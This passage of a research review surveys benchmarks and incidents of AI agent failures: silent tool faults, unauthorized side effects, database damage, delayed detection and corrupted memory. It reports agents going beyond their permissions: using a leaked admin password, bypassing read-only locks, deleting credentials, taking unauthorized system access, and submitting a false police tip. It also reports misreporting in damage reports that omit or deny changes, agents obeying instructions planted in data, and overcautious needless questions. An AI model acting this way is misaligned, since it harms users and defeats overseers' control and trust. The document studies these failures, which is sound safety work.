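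The second experiment tested two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 of these situations. Each model attempted each situation twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. In both conditions, the same program blocked unsafe actions, and the model could make up to eight proposals per attempt.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
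|---|---|---|
| Tasks certified as complete (of 58) | 9 | 30 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

With the recommendation, each model completed every situation that it completed with the evidence alone. The small models evidently struggled to turn evidence into a safe next step, but the result doesn't show that they needed a planner, because Zhu, Chen and colleagues didn't test recommendations from the fixed rules, which had done equally well in the first experiment. Stronger models may benefit less from recommendations. The program also received a complete list of possible outcomes in advance, which a harness dealing with real services wouldn't have.

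### Results that are wrong but look normal

A timeout at least shows that something may be wrong. Kraishan compared how agents responded to visible and silent faults in simulated tasks such as trading, booking travel and managing files. The study tested six models, one reasoning and one standard model from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), in 1,920 trials of at most 15 tool calls each.

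Kraishan planned one fault for each faulty trial. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item. After the fault, the tools worked normally, except that a tool that had disappeared stayed unavailable. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

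A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| All faults with an error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

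The last row shows how often agents reported problems that didn't exist. If they were just as likely to do so when the value was wrong, they actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44. The same calculation gives 88% for faults with an error message.

Across all the faults, reasoning models were about as likely to recover as standard models from the same families. They reported problems 9 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10 points more often. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it, so the true difference in detection may be smaller.

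Wrong values didn't clearly change the final state, which matched a fault-free run in 60.4% of these trials, close to the 63.3% baseline given earlier. But this comparison would miss an error such as an agent reading the wrong account balance and reporting it to a customer, because the account itself stays unchanged. Also, 27% of trials ran out of steps at the limit of 15 calls.

#### Newer models and a more explicit warning

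For the two Claude models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

A stronger prompt had more effect in ToolMaze, a benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The prompt warned agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. ToolMaze has 400 tasks, each with a fault-free version and four faulty ones, and a limit of 25 steps. Faults either produced an error message or silently returned a wrong result, and they affected either one call or every call to the tool. The nine models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than Kraishan's models but no longer the latest.

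| Task success | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, one call | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, every call | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Silent fault, one call | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Silent fault, every call | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Without faults, Claude succeeded on 77% of tasks and Gemini on 71%. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often on average than from visible ones. The two prompting results don't necessarily conflict. Kraishan asked for a brief check, whereas the ToolMaze prompt included a warning about failures and instructions for handling them. Kraishan also tested the instruction on only one model family and measured detection separately from recovery.

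Increasing model size may improve fault recovery only slowly. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success on fault-free tasks, but only a 5-point rise in recovery from faults. This comparison is rough because there are few models and they come from different developers.

#### When retrying returns the same wrong answer

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers repeat a run with the same fault to test whether a fix works. Mazumder and Lia used it to test five agents on 120 scenarios. The agents were based on Gemini (in two harnesses), DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. DeepSeek passed the most scenarios (105) and Llama the fewest (77). On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, refusals and other tool errors, but only 48% of those with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant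 or empty results.

In one scenario, a user asked for the latest population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. DeepSeek labeled the figure as old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its score on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every fix that Mazumder and Lia tried. Asking the same source again usually returns the same outdated figure, so the agent has to check the date or consult a source that isn't also outdated.

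## Which effects count as side effects

An agent can work from current information, get accurate results and still change something that nobody wanted changed. Such a change is a *side effect*. The term could cover any change beyond the stated goal, any change outside what the user authorized, or any change that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Even ordinary changes can count as side effects under one definition but not another.

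| What happens | Beyond the stated goal? | Outside what the user authorized? | Would not have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the flight the traveller asked for | No | No | Yes |
| The airline's server logs the agent's searches | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent saves fares in a temporary file, then deletes it | Only during the run | No | Only during the run |
| The agent deletes a temporary file that someone else made | Yes | Yes, unless the user asked for a clean-up | Yes |
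| The agent moves a meeting, and the calendar emails every guest | Yes | Depends on whether the user expected the emails | Yes |
| The hotel requires a passport number, which the agent sends although the traveller would have refused | No, because the booking needs it | Yes | Yes |

The goal-based definition counts a log entry that nobody would mind, but excuses the passport number because it is a means to the goal.

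Comparison with inaction has one clear advantage. If the airline raises a fare during the run, the fare would have risen anyway, so the change isn't the agent's. But this definition also counts the booking itself, so someone has to subtract the requested changes and decide how much the others matter. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests learning agents in a simulated environment, measures how far the state has moved from a baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead rewards an agent for keeping later tasks possible. By that standard, a log entry is harmless, while deleting the only copy of a file is not. (The next section looks at comparisons with inaction over time.)

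The authorization-based definition suits agents best, because it gives sensible answers in most of these cases and makes the user's wishes the test. It is hard to apply, though, because users give much of their permission by implication. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict rule for interpreting that permission, under which anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it, even if it serves the user's goal. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of some code, and it deleted branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

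A request to delete files does not authorize every deletion. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained two junk files. Three of them also deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of the live system's credentials.

Sometimes an agent can't finish the task without doing something the user would refuse. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) treats this as a trade-off between completing the task and avoiding the side effect. If authorization is the test, the agent should ask the user about the passport number rather than decide alone, even if the room sells out in the meantime.

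Whether an effect was authorized is a separate question from whether it was harmful. A traveller can authorize a disastrous booking, and an unauthorized comment on a support ticket may do no damage.

Reading private data can exceed an agent's permission without changing anything in an outside system. Such a read is not a side effect in the sense used here, but some benchmarks count it as a violation. *OverAct* (2026) counts tool calls that access more private data than the task needs. In the tests in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), collecting too much data was the most common violation. Violation rates from these benchmarks aren't comparable with rates from benchmarks that count only changes.

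### SABENCH

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH to measure what it calls *collateral damage*, the unauthorized changes an agent makes while carrying out an ordinary request. The benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a starting state, a list of authorized changes and conditions the final state must meet.

A program extracts every successful change from the record of a run, noting the tool, the action, the item, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the organisation could see the result. If W is the set of these changes, then

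collateral damage = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit),

where the backslash means "excluding". A_explicit is the task's list of authorized changes. A_implicit contains only one kind of change, marking an email as read when the agent also replies to it, forwards it or files it. The program separately replays all the changes on the starting state to check whether the agent met the goal. No language model judges the result.

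In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a slow service. The complaint is in the inbox, and the ticket system contains a related ticket. The authorized list contains only a reply to the client. Four of the eleven models tested met the goal but also added a comment to the ticket, which counts as collateral damage.

Each task contains one of four traps.

| Trap | Example request | What the agent shouldn't do | Runs with collateral damage |
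|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Pick one of two matching emails without asking | 38.8% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest request for a document packet | Reply to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move the 22 April review to 11 a.m. | Send new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also comment on the linked ticket | 11.0% |

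On the 45 ambiguous tasks, the list of authorized changes is empty, so any change a model makes before asking a clarifying question is a violation. The instructions required the models to ask when a request was ambiguous.

Overall, the models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 252 (12.8%) had collateral damage, and 192 of those were on ambiguous tasks. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal, even if the agent forwards the wrong email. When the request was clear, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal had collateral damage.

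The tasks also vary in what surrounds the item that the user wants changed. The last column below follows from the paper's other figures.

| Surroundings | Tasks | Collateral damage, all requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: no closely related items | 62 | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Dependent: part of an email thread, a recurring series or a group of tickets | 40 | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
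| Externally reachable: people outside the organisation are involved | 48 | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Cross-tool: related items exist in other tools | 51 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |

The paper reports that dependent and cross-tool tasks had about twice the collateral damage of the others. All of that difference comes from ambiguous requests, with none visible when the request was clear. Agents may be more likely to guess when the possible targets are linked, but only eight of the dependent tasks were ambiguous, so the 76.1% figure could depend heavily on how those eight were written.

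Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed greatly in how often they caused collateral damage. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek caused collateral damage in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage may be general caution, since it responded to 17.3% of the clear requests with a needless question instead of acting, more than any other model. Each of the eleven models attempted every task only once, and newer models have replaced most of them.

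A stricter prompt had a similar drawback. It instructed three models to ask before changing anything visible outside the organisation or anything the user hadn't named. Collateral damage fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### What decides the damage in a database

SABENCH records whether a change was authorized but not how bad it was. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured the damage. They compared database engines (the software that stores the data), permissions for the agent's account, and filters that block dangerous commands before they reach the database. In a simulated shop, they marked every fiftieth live record as protected. They counted a run as causing permanent loss if it destroyed or altered a protected record beyond what the task required and the engine's own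 recovery tools couldn't restore it.

The first experiment used no AI. Scripts carried out 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, though not every mistake was possible on every engine. Without backups, between 15 and 18 of the mistakes caused permanent loss on each engine, and the engines differed on only one mistake. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, none caused permanent loss, whether recovery began at once or ten minutes later. Kaya and colleagues regard this as a check that the instructions work. They took the backup just before the mistake, so no later work was at risk. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

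Restricted accounts and filters stopped different mistakes. An account limited to reading and editing data prevented every table deletion and every change to a table's structure, but no mass updates. The stronger filter blocked every mass update but only two thirds of the structural changes. It may do worse elsewhere, because Kaya and colleagues wrote it alongside the list of mistakes. Neither safeguard stopped a clean-up meant for test data from running on live data, because the command was ordinary and the account had permission to run it.

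In the second experiment, agents attempted tasks on nine engines. The main results come from four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with 432 runs per engine and account type. The table shows six of the engines. The default account often had full control of the database.

| Engine | Loss before recovery, default account | Permanent loss, default account | Original records lost, default account | Original records lost, restricted account |
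|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Cassandra and ClickHouse lost about as much data as the others at first but recovered most of it. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before anyone deletes or empties a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes, and the recovery drill ran within seconds. An operator who noticed the deletion after those eight minutes could not have recovered the table this way. MySQL might do better on a real server, because Kaya and colleagues had cleared a log that could have helped rebuild the data.

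The restricted account helped where it blocked the command that caused the loss. On Valkey, agents mostly lost original records by running a command that empties a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run it. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the account could still delete rows, since normal work requires it. In a task about freeing disk space, agents sometimes deleted a table's rows when the database blocked them from emptying or deleting the table. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse, between a third and just over half of the losses of original records happened because agents obeyed an instruction that the researchers had planted in the data.

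The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With the default account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models.

How much counts as damage depends on what the user authorized. Of the 392 runs with permanent loss under the default account, 215 destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of these, the user had listed the tables that the application needed and told the agent to remove anything else, and the backup wasn't on the list. The request literally authorized the deletion. Kaya and colleagues counted it as damage because operators rely on backups, but they reported the loss of original records separately. On PostgreSQL, the damage rate is 13.7% if backup-only losses are included and 4.9% if they aren't.

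Some agents also exceeded their permissions. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. In 106 runs with the restricted account, the agent's results included the password. The agent used it in 24 of those runs, mostly to make a structural change that the user had requested but the account couldn't make.

Among 739 runs that damaged something, about one in five left no usable account of the damage from the agent. In 123 runs, the agent wrote no report, usually because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. At least 26 of the 616 written reports failed to mention the change or denied it. The true share may be higher than one in five, because Kaya and colleagues reread only the reports that their scoring program had flagged.

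Kaya and colleagues used only small models that ran on a laptop, as a source of realistic mistakes, so the rates don't carry over to frontier models. The built-in recovery features and the commands each account can run don't depend on the model.

### When users leave the boundary unstated

A natural objection to these benchmarks is that they specify exactly what the agent may do, which real users rarely do. How this affects the results depends on whether the limits on the agent's actions appear in its instructions or only in the scoring rules.

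Writing the boundary into the instructions tends to lower the rate. Qu and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that differed only in a statement of what the agent was allowed to do.

| Model | Runs with out-of-scope actions, boundary stated | Boundary removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

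The size of the effect is uncertain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the files and other details. The harness made a larger difference than the statement. In the main set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

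Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found a much larger effect when an agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a language model play the user from there. In the read-only scenario, all three models tested got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, while Kimi K3 still did in 13% of runs. The first two had apparently treated the lock as a fault to repair. A benchmark that always included the rule would not have shown that these two models get around the protection without it.

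In SABENCH, the agent never sees the list of authorized changes, so it can't use the list as a guide. However, the scoring rules could be stricter than a real user would be, which would make the rates too high. Three people judged 106 possible changes without knowing how SABENCH had classified them. They reached a majority on 78 and agreed with SABENCH on 72 of those. In the other six cases, they considered the change authorized, but SABENCH had counted it as a violation. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28, so no boundary between authorized and unauthorized changes would suit everyone.

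SABENCH's overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if an agent may make any extra change to an item it already has permission to change. It falls to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the organisation count. The models' ranking stays broadly the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user only asked questions, but the models edited files in 6% to 31% of runs. A human reviewer disagreed with three of ten sampled verdicts because the edits affected only comments or documentation. Excluding such edits might remove nearly half of the violations, though ten verdicts is a very small sample.

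The rates also depend on how often tasks offer an unauthorized shortcut. Cao and colleagues included one in every task, alongside a permitted route, and the most capable models took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test and don't claim that agents overstep this often in normal use.

Evidence from normal use is harder to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's actions. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request. In 38.3%, it had broken an explicit instruction, so stating a boundary doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it. These percentages are shares of objections, not of sessions or runs, so they can't confirm or correct the benchmark rates. Only 11 objections concerned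 damage that was hard to reverse, which is somewhat reassuring, but the count excludes any damage that developers didn't notice.

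## Side effects that surface late

People sometimes discover damage weeks after the agent run that caused it. The effect may happen long after the agent acts, and it may then go unnoticed for some time. *Detection delay* is the time between the effect and its discovery. The examples below are invented.

| Action on 1 March | Effect | Discovery | Wait before the effect | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
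| The agent emails an itinerary to the wrong address | 1 March | 20 March, when the traveller asks where it is | None | 19 days |
| The agent schedules a monthly job that empties a folder still in use | 1 April | 1 April, when a colleague can't open a file | 31 days | Hours |
| The agent saves "prefers airport hotels", which was true of one trip only | 3 May, when a later run books an airport hotel | 10 May, when the traveller arrives | 63 days | 7 days |

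The misdirected email does harm as soon as it is sent, before anyone notices, so finding it sooner only limits the later consequences. The scheduled job does no harm for a month, so anyone who reads the list of scheduled jobs in March can cancel it before it deletes anything.

The detection delay for the saved preference depends on what counts as the effect. It is a week if measured from the hotel booking, but 70 days if measured from 1 March, when the stored record was first wrong. The earlier date is more useful for working out how many runs the record could have influenced.

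The folder is still intact on 1 March, so an end-of-run inspection like the ones that found harm missing from the agent's record would find no damage. The inspector would have to look at the schedule and work out what the job will do.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to make agents take late effects into account when they act. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. On each step, the agent received

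r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and s′ is a *baseline*, an imagined state to compare with s. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets how heavily that distance counts against the agent. The choice of baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for.

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. It also penalises changes that the agent didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Because eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, agents learned to take the dish off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*.
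- The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another test, the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a belt that would break it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent keeps paying a penalty while it is intact. Some agents collected the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. The researchers call this *offsetting*.
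- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had behaved as it did until its last action and then done nothing. The agent pays for each change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to reverse a rescue.

Stepwise inaction misses late effects. Suppose the agent moves a vase from the floor to the belt in step 1 and then waits. In step 3, the vase falls off the end and breaks. For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 whenever the vase is broken in the actual state but intact in the baseline.

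| Baseline | Step 1: vase goes on the belt | Step 2: vase still on the belt | Step 3: vase breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, projected forward | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

By step 3, the agent's last action was to wait. The stepwise baseline replaces that action with doing nothing, and the vase still breaks, so the agent gets no penalty. Penalties based on the starting-state and inaction baselines do count the breakage, but only once it happens, so they don't count it either if the run ends after step 1.

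Krakovna and colleagues repair this by projecting both courses forward. After each action, a simulator runs two futures in which the agent does nothing more. One begins from the actual state and the other from the stepwise baseline. The penalty compares them at every later moment and gives distant differences less weight:

(1 − γ) × (difference now + γ × difference one step later + γ² × difference two steps later + …),

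where γ is a number between 0 and 1. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the two futures are alike for two steps, and from then on the vase is broken in one and intact in the other. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is

0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.9² = 0.81.

At steps 2 and 3, the vase breaks in both futures, so those steps add no penalty. The agent therefore receives the whole penalty for the action that caused the damage, before the damage occurs. A related method by Turner and colleagues compares the two futures at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that moment.

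The discount factor γ limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. If the vase would break 50 steps later, the penalty with γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and an agent could ignore it. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.61.

The experiments used *gridworlds*, simulated rooms of a few squares. Two measures of deviation did best with the projected baseline. One, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. The other, attainable utility, compares how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals. Both avoided interference and offsetting and distinguished serious from slight damage. The tests weren't designed to isolate late effects, so the argument for projection rests more on its logic than on these results.

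#### Why real systems lack the model

The gridworld agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that their exact measure, which compares every pair of states, isn't practical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

To predict the later effects of the saved hotel preference, a harness would have to simulate the traveller's next trips, the later runs that plan them, and the hotels' prices and cancellation rules. It would also have to model how the surrounding software treats the agent's output, which even the software's developers may not have thought through.

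Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant whose model wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the software running the assistant had reserved. Any content in that file activated a routine in which the model answered with a fixed token if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that token from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. A simulation would have predicted this only if it included both the routine and the token removal.

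Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define as a baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, which is worse than spilling coffee in it, so the agent would receive no penalty for a spill. The same problem would arise for an agent halfway through moving a database, since stopping there would leave only part of the data moved.

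A harness can still predict some delayed side effects by comparing records of scheduled jobs, expiry dates and recurring payments before and after a run. This would catch the job that empties the folder, but not the saved preference, whose effect depends on how later runs use it.

### Failures that stayed silent for up to 60 days

Forecasting cannot help once a side effect has happened unnoticed. The practical questions are then how long it takes to discover and who discovers it. Wu studied both in one running system, an assistant that sends its owner messages and reports through WhatsApp and Discord. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac and uses language models from eight providers. Its defences included 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks that compare the system with written rules.

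Twenty-two incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 met the study's conditions. Each reached the live system, went through a period when every automated indicator looked healthy, and later received a full written analysis. Wu sorted them by how the failure escaped notice.

| How the failure escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | An unusual character stopped a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
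| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| A layer of software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | An alert gave only a generic error code, when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| A language model or fallback program turned the failure into plausible output | 4 | Error text became a news analysis |
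| Somebody skipped a step, or the diagnostic tools were themselves blocked | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The failure in the news analysis began when one malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail. A logging mistake then stored the error messages where the next job's research notes should have been. The model in that job was supposed to look for themes, and it wrote a confident report on a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible" because the user gets convincing false content instead of an error message.

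#### Who noticed

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of them, often through a vague impression that a report looked thin or hadn't arrived. Software tests found almost none, partly because any failure that a test caught early never became a silent incident. But the tests and checks also kept passing during most of the incidents.

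Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the rule-based checks could have prevented them. The checks that existed before each incident would have fully caught none and given some warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking that kind of thing. The checks written afterwards could block repeats of 13.

A daily review by a language model found some real problems, including a fabricated report. The review also had two bugs, one of which made it falsely report that a message had been cut short.

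#### Why the longest silences sat between components

The 60-day backup failure shows how a fault can persist when every part works as designed. The Mac's privacy controls denied the scheduled job access to the external disk. Over several weeks, the operator tested and ruled out six other explanations, including file ownership and a loose connection. The same privacy controls were also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output because they had been denied access. The operator's scripts logged that output as normal.

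The backup script would have passed a test on its own. The fault lay in the combination of the script, the scheduler that started it and the operating system's permissions, and testers can only test combinations they think of. In another incident, developers wrote, tested and deployed a new daily job but never added it to the scheduler. Because the job never ran, it produced no errors or log entries for a monitor to detect.

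Wu concludes that how long a fault goes unnoticed depends on how far it is from anything that observes it, not on how complicated the code is. This is only a plausible pattern, because Wu looked at 22 incidents and did not formally measure distance or complexity.

The study is also limited to one system, one machine and one owner, who may read reports more attentively than most. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped to build the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper together, with no independent annotators. Failures that were still undetected in June are missing from the data, so the longest delays may be too. Many of the incidents were omissions rather than side effects, but an omission such as a failed backup matters here because it removes the remedy for some later mistake without anyone knowing.

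#### A false tip and a missed transcript

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On the police page, it filled in a form indicating it might have information about a case.

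The submission took effect the same day, but the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the company had taken more than two months to find out. When the police searched their records, they found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

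Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases of this kind as one of four categories and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because of the spam label, not because the problem was detected early. If an investigator had followed up the tip in July, a warning in October would have come too late to save the investigator's time or spare a family.

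Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The model's instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts before publishing its first account of such incidents in July, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January case. Staff found that set only in August, while collecting material for METR.

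The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible internet access, and found no other cases as serious. Nobody had examined the January transcript for about seven months. Logging everything an agent does helps detect problems sooner only if someone searches the right logs.

### How a wrong record spreads

A wrong record stays in an agent's memory, where many later runs can read it and write new records of their own.

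Suppose the agent saves "prefers airport hotels" after a trip with an early flight. The next month, another run retrieves the record, books an airport hotel in Madrid, and saves "stayed at the airport again in Madrid". The two records now seem to confirm each other, like the repeated wrong date in the Lisbon booking. If the traveller corrects the original preference, the Madrid record remains, and a third run may infer the preference from it again.

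*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes *propagation*, in which an existing error affects what an agent does, from *reproduction*, in which the agent's experience leads it to store the error again in a new form. The Madrid booking is propagation, and the new record about it is reproduction. Deleting the original record stops only the influence that comes directly from it.

Other stored state can cause similar trouble. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that a saved preference can set the default values of a tool call without anyone noticing. An old summary can override newer evidence because it is easier to retrieve, and a login the user meant to be temporary can still give access long afterwards. The survey found more research on storing and retrieving such state than on controlling or repairing it, and describes rollback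 as the rarest capability.

Wrong records can persist in an agent's memory and cause errors later. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in the memory of a Qwen3-VL model, and 80% of the altered records were still there at the end of the dialogue. The altered records raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. When asked to find the fault without feedback on its answer, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the fault to the way it had answered, because the record appeared to support the answer.

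*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) planted one wrong subtotal in a chain of sums, where each step relied on a condensed memory of the previous ones. When eight steps followed the error, an average of 7.3 of them came out wrong with a Llama model and 7.0 with Claude Sonnet, compared with none when no error was planted. Supplying the correct figure at the end rarely helped, and in chains of four or more steps it recovered at most 8% of the loss. The model could not recalculate the later sums because the condensed memory no longer contained the original entries. Giving those entries priority in memory delayed the problem until they no longer fitted.

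These studies measure what happens after an error enters memory, not how often one does.

### Tracing and repairing what depended on a record

Deleting a faulty record from an agent's memory leaves its consequences in place, while wiping the whole memory also destroys everything useful. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method between these two, which starts after a run has failed and somebody has identified the faulty record.

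1. The harness's logs provide a graph of dependency edges between stored records, claims, plans, tool calls and answers.
2. The method follows these edges forward from the faulty record. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. It spares any claim, plan or record that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty record, marks the unsupported results as invalid, and reruns only the steps that feed into the final answer.

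The benchmark has 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all run with GPT-4o. The planted records were corrupted, out of date, about another user, or distorted when the agent summarised older records. The researchers first checked whether each method corrected the answer. They then gave a fresh agent the repaired memory and the user's last request to see whether the failure came back. The third column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

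| Repair | Answers corrected (of 150) | Corrected and still right on the second attempt | Harmless records kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace dependencies, rerun selected steps | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, rerun nearly everything | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |
| Ask a language model what to repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Wipe the memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
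| Delete every record the run had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 79% | 4.1 |

The selective method corrected the most answers (85.3%, against 77.3% for repair by the language model) and needed fewer model calls. But the failure came back in 26.6% of the cases it had corrected, against 12.1% for the language model. The language model therefore made more lasting repairs than the selective method, and rerunning nearly everything made the most, at four times the selective method's cost. Most of the repairs that didn't last involved out-of-date records.

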